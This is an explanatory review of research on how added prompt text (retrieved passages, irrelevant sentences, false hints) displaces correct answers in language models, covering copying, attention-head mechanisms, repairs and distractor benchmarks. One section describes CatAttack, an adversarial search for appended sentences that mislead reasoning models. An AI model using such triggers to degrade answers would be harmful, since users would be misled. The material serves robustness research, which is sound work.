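# Side effects of supplying facts in a language model's prompt

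## Facts in the prompt, facts in the weights, and kinds of wrong answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can draw on facts stored during training in its weights, the model's internal numbers, or on facts in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. In-context injection means supplying a fact in the prompt while leaving the weights unchanged. It is an easy way to give a model information about recent events, a private document or a user's circumstances, but it has side effects. The added text can change the answer to an unrelated question, displace a correct answer, or lead the model to make something up when it would otherwise have abstained (declined to answer).

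### From prompt to answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that the average English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the probabilities sum to one, a correct token can lose probability either because its own logit falls or because a competitor's logit rises. A one-unit rise in the competitor's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to the correct token's by about 2.7.

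A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn the input into logits, and there can be from under a billion to trillions of them. Training adjusts them over a vast amount of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a good model that is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* assigns a high probability to "Charles" as the next word. The model computes that answer with the same weights it uses for every other question, rather than looking it up in a table of facts.

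Attention is the mechanism by which earlier tokens influence later ones. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it, at its simplest, as a weighted sum. At each layer, the model updates its representation of a token by mixing in representations of the tokens before it, in proportions that depend on how well they match. (These proportions are also called weights, but the model computes them afresh for each prompt.) Many attention heads do this in parallel. Each head uses a softmax to compute its proportions, so they sum to one and every earlier token gets some share, however small. A sentence added to the prompt therefore enters the calculation even if it is irrelevant to the question.

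### How facts get into a prompt, and why not into the weights

A user may type a fact into the question, but the model often also receives a good deal of text that the user never typed. The operator of a chat service places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's words. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also lists the results of tool calls and snippets of conversation. Some assistants keep notes about a user as a "memory" and insert them into later conversations. A developer can also write the fact as an explicit correction, with a label such as "New Fact". This last use is in-context editing, which is in-context injection that aims to replace one particular answer with another. Labels may identify who supplied a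 passage, but the model still has to determine which questions the passage applies to.

The rival approach, weight editing, changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. Researchers proposed it because stored facts can be false or go out of date. An edit has to carry over to rewordings of the question (generalization) and leave unrelated answers alone (specificity, one form of what the field also calls locality). *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) argued that existing editors had trouble with specificity, since updating parameters could make a model forget other facts or wrongly change similar ones. The editors also needed heavy computation, and customers of a commercial model could not access its weights. Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids these difficulties, and Zheng and colleagues rated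 prompting as the method with fewer side effects. Part of that advantage is guaranteed because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever a model picks up from a prompt is gone when the conversation ends. Only experiments can show whether the added text disturbs other answers while it is in the prompt.

### Stored errors and context-induced errors

A stored error is a wrong or outdated answer that a model gives when the prompt supplies no fact. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo in 2021 instead of Paris. Weight editing is meant to correct stored errors.

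A context-induced error is a wrong or irrelevant answer that a model gives when a text is added to the prompt, but not without that text. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of", which it completes correctly and with confidence. When the prompt begins with "Japan is in Asia", which is true but not about Greece, the probability of "Asia" goes up. If the model then writes "Asia", the error is context-induced.

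An experimenter cannot tell the type of a wrong answer from the answer alone, so they ask the same question with and without the added text, keep everything else the same, and sort the pairs of answers. The figures below are invented results for 100 questions.

| Without the text | Right with it | Wrong with it | Abstained with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 52 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
| Wrong | 14 | 10 | 1 | 25 |
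| Abstained | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 23 | 7 | 100 |

In this example the text raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and slightly reduces the number of wrong answers, from 25 to 23. But 13 of those 23 are new, with six replacing correct answers and seven replacing abstentions. The text also corrected 14 stored errors. The model answered ten questions wrongly both times. Where the wording is the same, the stored error survived, but a different wrong answer may have come from the text.

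Correct answers can also turn into abstentions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a model that named the San Francisco 49ers when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but replied "Not enough information" once it had retrieved passages. The second reply isn't false, but the user has lost a correct answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had complete evidence for each question, and in some conditions the conversation also contained an earlier wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly from the evidence alone. When the user had insisted on the wrong answer, the model abstained on 34 of these, adopted the wrong answer on 19, gave a different wrong answer on 12, and gave no single answer on two. About half of the 67 losses were abstentions, which an accuracy score counts the same as false answers.

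A change in average accuracy can hide large gains and losses on individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions and measured the change in accuracy on each question. The mean of these changes is the ordinary change in accuracy. The mean of their absolute values, which they call instability, also counts gains and losses that cancel out in the ordinary mean. They also examined the tenth of questions with the largest drops. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points on average, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth fell by 21.5 points. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average and by 26.2 on the worst tenth. The newer gpt-5.5 was steadier, with a drop of at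 most 12.2 points on the worst tenth in any of four benchmarks. The questions most affected differed between models. On MMLU-Pro the average correlation between models was zero, so a list of fragile questions made for one model is of little use for another.

The pseudo-words contained no facts, so these results are a reason not to read too much into a single changed answer. Answers also change by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, one trial in each condition will show a right-to-wrong change in a quarter of cases even when the text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers per question in each condition. They also drew imitation "with text" and "without text" groups from the no-text answers alone, measured the instability between them, and subtracted it from their results.

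*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* uses one answer per condition, so some of the individual changes it reports are presumably noise. But noise produces about as many gains as losses, and Nvidia's Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18 when an assistant turn had confidently stated the wrong answer. Chance does not explain that net fall of 16.1 percentage points (95% interval 12.2 to 19.9). The breakdown of the 468 gpt-oss questions is more vulnerable to noise, because those questions were chosen for being answered correctly the first time and any change can only lower the score.

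The instructions also have to match, and often they do not. In *In RAG We Trust?* the model scored 83.7% without any passages, about six points higher than with the clean retrieved passages. But the prompt with passages included an instruction to answer only from them, which the prompt without passages could not contain. When the passages were true but off-topic, the model abstained in all 147 runs. The instruction may therefore explain the Kaepernick reply just as well as the passages do.

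*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Its experiment supplied facts that belonged to a different question and scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.005 under a strict prompt and 0.231 under a permissive one, which let them combine the supplied facts with their own knowledge. Models under the strict prompt also scored close to zero with no facts at all, so their low score is not evidence that the wrong facts did harm. The experiment had no matching run without facts for the permissive prompt, so the damage from the wrong facts remains unknown.

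### Irrelevant answers, invented answers and "hallucination"

Context-induced errors differ in where their content comes from. Niu and colleagues used a prompt that states "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and then asks what color mangoes are on the inside. The answer "Ottawa" would be irrelevant because it repeats a fact from the prompt that has nothing to do with the question. An invented answer has content with no source. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model praises its unique collections. Readers can often recognize an irrelevant answer by finding its words in the prompt, but an invented answer may fit the question perfectly and give no such clue. The error taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) makes a related distinction between output that contradicts the supplied text and output that adds baseless information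 to it.

Researchers call many of these errors "hallucinations", but they use the word in two senses. It can mean a fluent statement that is false about the world, or a statement unsupported by the text that the model was supposed to use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. An answer can be one without being the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text. If the model had answered 2001, that would have been a factuality hallucination but not a faithfulness hallucination.

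Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and treat truth about the world as a separate concept, factuality. By their definition, the outdated Tokyo answer is not a hallucination, since it agrees with what the model learned. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include factually incorrect content in their definition, so the same answer would be a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives the practical reason for the narrower usage, which is that a test of support needs only the evidence the model should have relied on, not the outside authority on what is true that a test of factuality needs.

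The choice affects which answers count as successes in an experiment. When researchers test editing, they often supply a false fact so that the model cannot have known it beforehand, and they count it as a success if the model repeats that fact. In a test of whether a model catches false information, the same answer would count as a failure.

### Five classes of context

Whether added text helps or harms depends partly on how it relates to the question. Kukreja and colleagues sort added texts into five classes, which they illustrate with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", where the correct next word is "Berlin".

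| Class | Relation to the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
| Counterfactual | States a competing answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
| Related | States the same kind of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." |
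| Random | A token or short string with no meaningful content | "Calculator." |

Older studies often called any context that lacks the answer "irrelevant". Niu and colleagues objected that this term covers "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and a nonsense sentence, although one would expect them to have quite different effects on a question about Greece. Niu and colleagues use "counterfactual" for false statements about a different subject, such as "Japan is in Africa" before the question about Greece, whereas Kukreja and colleagues use it for context that gives a wrong answer to the question itself. Results for "counterfactual" text in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

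How a text is classified depends on the question. "The capital of France is Paris" is golden context for a question about the capital of France and related context for one about the capital of Germany. The scheme fits single sentences best, since a retrieved page may contain the answer in one line, a competing answer in another, and several unrelated paragraphs. "Distractor", the usual word for text that does not help answer the question, is a looser term. It can refer to a random word, an unrelated sentence, or a passage on the right topic that lacks the answer.

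## An unrelated sentence before a factual question

The simplest way to look for these side effects is to put one true, unrelated sentence before a question that a model can already answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues did this with five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. All five are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The questions were unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". They came from LRE, a public collection of facts grouped by relation, such as a country and its capital or a fruit and its color.

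The unrelated text, or prefix, was either a sentence of about 12 tokens on a subject such as mechanics, farming or the weather, or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. The researchers discarded any paragraph that mentioned the subject of the question, its answer, a word close in meaning to the answer, or another answer of the same kind, so the text contained no hints or competing answers.

The table shows how much each prefix moved the logit of "Berlin". The last column converts each shift into a change in the odds of "Berlin", assuming every other logit stays the same.

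| Prefix | Class | Shift in logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Golden | +4.8 | 122 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Counterfactual | −2.6 | 0.07 |

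The multiplier is e raised to the power of the shift, so a shift of −1.1 cuts the odds to a third. If a model gave "Berlin" a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, "Computers are useful" would reduce the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. The longer sentence about computers would reduce the chance to 47%. Its shift is almost as large as that of the false claim about Munich.

The sentence about Paris helps even though it names the wrong city, probably because it shows the model what kind of answer to give. In a clearer case from Niu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about the Russian language in Russia, its top choices were "Spanish" and related words.

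### How large the effect is on average

On average, a golden prefix raised the correct answer's logit by 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the model, compared with 4.8 in the Germany example. The assumption that other logits stay fixed is also false. If a prefix lowers all logits by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change and the probabilities stay the same. The correct answer's lead, meaning its logit minus the highest competing logit, is a better measure of harm. Kukreja and colleagues report both the logit and the lead.

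| Model | Short prefix: logit | Short prefix: lead | Long prefix: logit | Long prefix: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, a short prefix lowers the correct answer's logit by 1.45. That would cut the answer's odds by about three-quarters if the other logits stayed fixed, but the strongest rival's logit also falls, so the correct answer's odds against that rival shrink by only about a quarter. In Qwen, the short prefix helps. Long paragraphs do more harm, reducing the correct answer's odds against its strongest rival to between 28% and 48% of their original value in all five models.

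The harm stops growing once the unrelated text reaches about 50 tokens, and it is about the same whether that text comes before, after or in the middle of the question. The default procedure inflates the figures for short sentences because it picked the most harmful sentence for each question. Choosing sentences at random produced the same pattern with less harm.

### Copying words from the prompt

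A prefix has a much more regular effect on its own words. In 2025, Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. A model raises the score of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is unrelated to the question. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on 15 LRE relations, with up to 100,000 pairs of prefix and question per relation. For each pair, they compared scores with and without the prefix for the correct answer and for a distracting token from the prefix, such as "Ottawa" before a question about mangoes.

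In Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant sentence raised the distracting token's logit by 4.92 on average. A single random word, such as "Promotion", raised its own logit by 4.01. The distracting token's logit rose in every model and with every type of prefix. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning affects the size of the boost, though the boost can occur without it.

These gains rarely produce a visible error by themselves. The irrelevant sentence multiplied the distracting token's probability by about 30, but only from 0.008% to 0.25%, so the model would still almost never write it.

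Copying also does not explain why the correct answer loses support. Raising the logit of a copied word such as "Ottawa" lowers the probability of "orange" but not its logit, yet in the same experiment the correct answer's logit fell by 1.23. The correct answer's probability fell from 38% to 35%, while the distracting token's rose by only a quarter of a percentage point. Other words in the sentence may have taken some of the rest.

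The fall in the correct answer's logit is less consistent than the copying. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured both effects in the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT model families. For Pythia-6.9B, irrelevant sentences raised the distracting token's logit by 2.69 and the correct answer's by 0.38. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the correct answer's logit fell by 0.53 in the same model. The two experiments used different prompts, and the choice of sentences and questions can evidently change whether the correct answer's logit rises or falls.

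### Where the answer loses support

A model predicts the next word from its internal representation at the last position of the prompt. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. Kukreja and colleagues looked for where in this process an unrelated sentence interferes.

The researchers first examined how the model processes the subject of the question. When a model processes "Germany", its feed-forward networks add information associated with Germany at that position. The researchers measured how much more these additions favored words linked to the subject than words linked to a different subject. An irrelevant prefix left this measure effectively unchanged, so the prefix had not removed the information about Germany. The networks also added associated information at the irrelevant words, such as information about computers at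 the position of "Computers".

Some attention heads then copy words from the prefix to the last position. To show that these heads respond to which word is present, the researchers swapped the content at one position while holding the heads' attention fixed. The heads' output shifted toward the new word. Part of this copying is a known behavior called induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B produces B when A appears again. But when the researchers removed the repeated A, the heads kept 7% to 26% of their copying effect, while heads that specialize in induction kept at most 4%. The researchers call the copying that remains "parroting".

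The heads that retrieve answers from the prompt mostly do not respond to an unrelated sentence as they do to evidence. The researchers identified middle-layer heads that attend strongly to the answer when a matching sentence, called a golden prefix, supplies it. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a golden prefix, and about 1% to unrelated filler.

That left the question of which heads contribute less to the correct answer once the prefix is there. The researchers ranked every head h by an intrusion score:

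score(h) = average over all test prompts of a × max(0, D_without − D_with)

Here, a is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant prefix. D is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit, calculated from how closely the head's output lines up with the direction that the model's final step converts into that token. D_without is measured on the question alone, and D_with on the question with its prefix. The max term counts only losses. If a head puts 40% of its attention on the prefix and its contribution falls from 1.5 to 1.0, that prompt adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the average. A head that copies "Computers" without lowering its contribution to "Berlin" scores zero, and so does a head whose contribution falls but that puts no attention on the prefix.

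The researchers call the high-scoring heads intrusion heads. They split the output of twenty such heads per model into the part that came from the prefix and the part that came from everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' support for distracting words rose by 7.08, of which 5.22 came from the prefix. Their support for the correct answer fell by 2.95, but only 0.04 of the fall came from the prefix, and the rest came from a weaker contribution by the question itself. The word "Computers" therefore lowers support for "Berlin" indirectly, because the heads pass on less of the question's support when the prefix is present.

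Two results limit how much this explains. First, the size of the loss varies greatly between models. In Llama, the twenty heads' support for the correct answer fell by only 0.06, while the answer's logit fell by 1.45, so most of the change must come from elsewhere in the network. Second, the researchers ran a control that replaced the irrelevant sentence with neutral filler of the same length. Compared with filler, the irrelevant sentence still promoted its own words, but much of its apparent effect on the correct answer disappeared. Much of the loss in these heads therefore seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt, and less from what the text is about.

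The intrusion heads also differ from the heads that Niu and colleagues linked to copying in Llama-3.1-8B. None of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 heads published for questions about capitals, but this is weak evidence because two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. The heads' positions are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 copying heads.

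Models can also depart from correct evidence in the prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, studied this in 7B and 8B versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators had marked hallucinations, or statements that the supplied text does not support. The researchers restarted each answer just before the unsupported fact. With the prompt intact, the models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time. When the researchers removed the information that attention carried over from the evidence, the rate dropped to between 8% and 14%.

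They then took the cases that still failed and strengthened the evidence's contribution at the decisive token. When they raised it to four times its normal strength, the models picked the token the evidence supported in 32.5% of cases, compared with 5% when they added a random signal of equal size. The evidence had reached the models' internal state, but its influence was too weak when they chose the token. In the experiments with irrelevant sentences, the weakened signal comes from the question rather than the evidence.

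### Repairs and what they cost

Kukreja and colleagues tested their account by altering the model's computation and checking whether the answer recovered. In one experiment, they ran each question with and without the prefix. In the run with the prefix, they replaced the attention heads' output at the last position, in the middle third of the layers, with the output from the run without it. This restored 41% to 90% of the logit the correct answer had lost. When the prefix was golden, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit, so these layers evidently carry both helpful and harmful context.

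Both ranges exclude Qwen. Its logit had risen after a short prefix, so there was no loss to recover, and the replacement had no clear effect after a long prefix. With a golden prefix, the replacement removed 33% of Qwen's benefit.

A more selective repair blocks attention to the added text in about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the heads in each model. The selection excludes heads that are important for retrieving answers from useful text. Blocking removes the added text's contribution and, because attention shares must sum to one, increases the remaining contributions. If a head had 20% of its attention on the added text, its other contributions are multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

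The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the block on four harder benchmarks, two of them in arithmetic, with four of the models. On average, it recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two Wikipedia passages, Llama scored 68% with only the two relevant passages and 18% with eight irrelevant ones added. The block raised its score to 47%. A broader block, covering the twenty top-scoring heads, including those that also retrieve useful evidence, recovered only 30% of the loss on average.

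The 57% figure depends on which test conditions enter the average. For PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the headline recovery is 63%, but it drops to 45% when averaged over only the conditions in which the researchers tried every repair. The block can also reduce accuracy. When one extra abstract happened to raise Pythia's PubMedQA accuracy from 62% to 66%, the block lowered it to 57%.

The same kind of block does surprisingly little on the simple factual questions used to find the heads. In Llama, blocking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.009 after a short prefix had lowered it by 1.45. The intrusion heads therefore seem to matter more for long prompts full of distracting passages than for a single stray sentence, at least in Llama. Someone must also tell the system which tokens to block. When a prompt contained both a golden and an irrelevant prefix, blocking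 attention to all of it made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

The most complete repair replaces the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text, and repeats this for every token of the answer. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. The researchers call it an oracle because it requires a clean version of the prompt, and anyone who had one could use it directly. In Llama, the replacement takes place at layer 30 of 32, where the next word is almost determined, so near-complete recovery is unsurprising and gives little evidence of where the damage began.

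### Separate copying heads or a shared set

Niu and colleagues reduced copying by turning off some of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads. To choose which ones, they gave each head an on-off switch and trained the switches to increase the correct answer's lead over the distracting token, with a penalty for every head turned off. For questions about capitals, this selected 36 heads. With those heads off, the distracting token's average rank among all possible next tokens fell from 38th to about 1,290th, compared with about 1,757th when there was no prefix. The correct answer's logit lead over it rose from 7.7 to 13.2, exceeding the 10.8 measured without a prefix. Most of the excess came from the correct answer's logit, which ended 1.7 above its level without a prefix, while the distracting token's logit ended 0.7 below its level without one.

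Turning these heads off lowered scores on arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks by at most three percentage points. But in the capitals test, the model ranked the correct answer first on average with or without the prefix, so that result reflects how strongly the model favored the correct answer, not how many errors were avoided.

The search found between 30 and 110 heads for each relation, and the sets differed, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads were specific to a relation. If so, a developer would need a separate repair for every type of fact. Zheng and Shi (2026) challenged that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using 19 types of relation and prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The added facts were true and of the same type as the question, so the experiment concerns related context rather than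 unrelated sentences.

Zheng and Shi kept only the cases in which the prefix cut the correct answer's lead over the distracting token by at least 0.5, which were about three-quarters of the total. They then searched for 80 heads to turn off, sometimes using one relation and sometimes a mixture of all of them. The set from the mixed search shared an average of about 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about six expected by chance. Turning off the mixed set was also slightly more effective, recovering 1.46 times the lost lead, compared with 1.40 times for sets found using the same relation they were tested on. Both more than restored the lead, as in the earlier study. Turning off heads that rarely turned up in the single-relation searches recovered only 0.08 of the lost lead.

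Turning off the mixed set also left the model's answers to ordinary questions nearly intact, while turning off the single-relation sets did more damage. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall that kind of fact. But a set found on one relation still works best on that relation.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. They measured how much more likely a model became to repeat a whole sentence from its prompt. They then turned off the heads that recurred across at least half of their 16 relations, which made up 2% to 4% of all heads, and this cut the effect by nearly half in three model families. It also raised average accuracy with a prefix from 60.7% to 64.5% and lowered accuracy without one by 2.3 points.

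All these studies found that a small minority of heads does much of the copying, that the model still holds the right answer while it copies, and that turning off a few heads can reduce the copying without badly impairing the model. According to the intrusion account, the model's support for the correct answer also drops, an effect that copying does not produce. The evidence for this drop is less consistent than the evidence for copying, which appears in every model the researchers tested.

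### From small base models to current assistants

Most of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, none newer than 2024, and asked for the answer immediately. People mostly use larger assistants that are further trained on instructions and often write out some reasoning first. When Niu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated but well-formed sentence no longer made the correct answer less likely, though it still encouraged copying. Such sentences raised the distracting token's logit by 4.58, about as much as in the base model, but they also raised the correct answer's logit by 0.11 and its average probability from 27% to 34%. A single random word still lowered that probability, from 27% to 24%.

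Instruction tuning similarly reduces the loss of accuracy in free-form answers. Liu and Chu put a true statement about something else, such as "Paris is part of France", before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" The accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. The tuned Mistral model lost no accuracy. Niu and colleagues found that this kind of statement made the correct next word more likely, so the base models presumably lost some of their accuracy because they failed to treat the prompt as a question to answer. Tuning helped less against a false statement about the question's own subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France", which lowered the tuned Llama's accuracy to 55.3%.

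In *Better and Worse with Scale*, larger Cerebras-GPT models were less affected by false claims in the prompt but somewhat more affected by irrelevant words. Between the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion, the boost to a false answer stated in the prompt fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost to a word from an irrelevant sentence rose from 3.02 to 4.61. The fitted curve implies that a model ten times larger copies irrelevant words about 23% more strongly. No one has shown that the curve continues up to the size of current commercial models.

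The intrusion heads carry over only partly between models. Kukreja and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared 13 of their 20 top-scoring heads. Blocking ten heads in the tuned version barely changed the correct answer's logit, by +0.006 after a short prefix and −0.017 after a long one. The prompts in this comparison also lacked the formatting that marks turns in a chat. In larger base models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, an irrelevant sentence still reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems, and the oracle replacement reversed the loss, but the researchers did not report the effect of blocking ten heads in these models.

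The pseudo-word experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang showed that text irrelevant to a question can change the answers of recent commercial models. Because these models' weights are private, outside researchers can observe only the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the cause is copying, weaker support from the question or something else.

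## Reasoning problems that contain an unneeded fact

In the experiments with unfinished sentences, researchers examined only the next word. In a mathematics or logic problem, the model writes several steps before it answers, and it can use an unneeded fact in one of them. Researchers test for this by adding a true statement that does not change the problem's answer.

### A stray number in the calculation

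Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that each cost $8 and last two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, which cost $48. The irrelevant fact is that her neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months.

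With that sentence added, the model made a different mistake under each of three prompting methods. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, it used the neighbor's 10 months instead of the two months a bar of soap lasts. It calculated that Maria spends 8 × 10 = $80 on soap "every 10 months", then multiplied by 12 to get $960. With ordinary step-by-step working, it calculated 8 × 12 = $96, which uses nothing from the added sentence but ignores how long a bar lasts. When it wrote a short program, it multiplied 12 by two instead of dividing and got $192.

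When Shi and colleagues added a sentence containing an unneeded fact to reasoning problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with step-by-step working fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. They tested each problem with several versions of the sentence, and the model answered every version correctly for only 6% of the problems. Part of the fall in accuracy may be a selection effect, because they kept only problems that at least one prompting method had already solved.

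In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added facts more closely related to the calculation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers called this set GSM-NoOp because the added clause requires no operation. They also made a version with one extra clause that does affect the answer, which can be compared with GSM-NoOp.

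| Model | Standard problem | Plus one needed clause | Plus an unneeded clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |

The three OpenAI models handled longer problems well when every clause was needed for the solution. Adding an unneeded clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, compared with one point for a needed clause.

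Some of the unneeded clauses are awkwardly worded, though. In one problem, the model must work out how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The listed prices are current, so the answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90. A human reader might also wonder why the problem says "assuming". The scores therefore probably reflect both distraction and real doubt about what the question means.

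### Trivia appended to problems for reasoning models

The o1 models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that would mislead such a model on any problem. Their procedure, CatAttack, started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had solved. GPT-4o made up to 20 attempts per problem to add text that would cause DeepSeek-V3 to answer incorrectly. It succeeded on 574 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

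The researchers checked by hand which additions left the problem's meaning intact, then selected three sentences that could follow any problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, one is a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one is the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They appended each to 225 problems. R1's normal error rate was 1.5%, and at least one of the three sentences led to an error in 4.5% of cases. For a smaller model trained on R1's output, the combined rate was 8.0%, or 2.83 times its normal rate.

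The combined rate gives a model three chances to fail, so the tripling is less impressive than it sounds. If the chance of an error in one run is 1.5%, three independent runs with nothing added would contain at least one error 4.4% of the time. The actual figure is presumably lower because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, but the comparison is still uneven.

On its own, the savings advice multiplied the error rate by 1.7 in R1 and by 1.94 in the smaller model. The question about 175 multiplied it by 2.0 in R1 and by 1.24 in the smaller model. It raised R1's error rate the most, and it suggests an answer rather than stating a fact. The fact about cats multiplied the smaller model's error rate by 1.24 but did not raise R1's, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In 28% of cases, the additions also made R1's response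 more than one and a half times as long as its response to the plain problem.

### Tests published in 2026

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari et al., 2026) pairs 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, with true hints that point toward a wrong answer. One question is which country Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint, that he married a German student in 1931, is about his second marriage. Adding the hints lowered average accuracy across nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from about 48% to 25% in Farsi and 23% in English. The share of answers that matched the hint rose from about 22% to 66% in Farsi and 67% in English.

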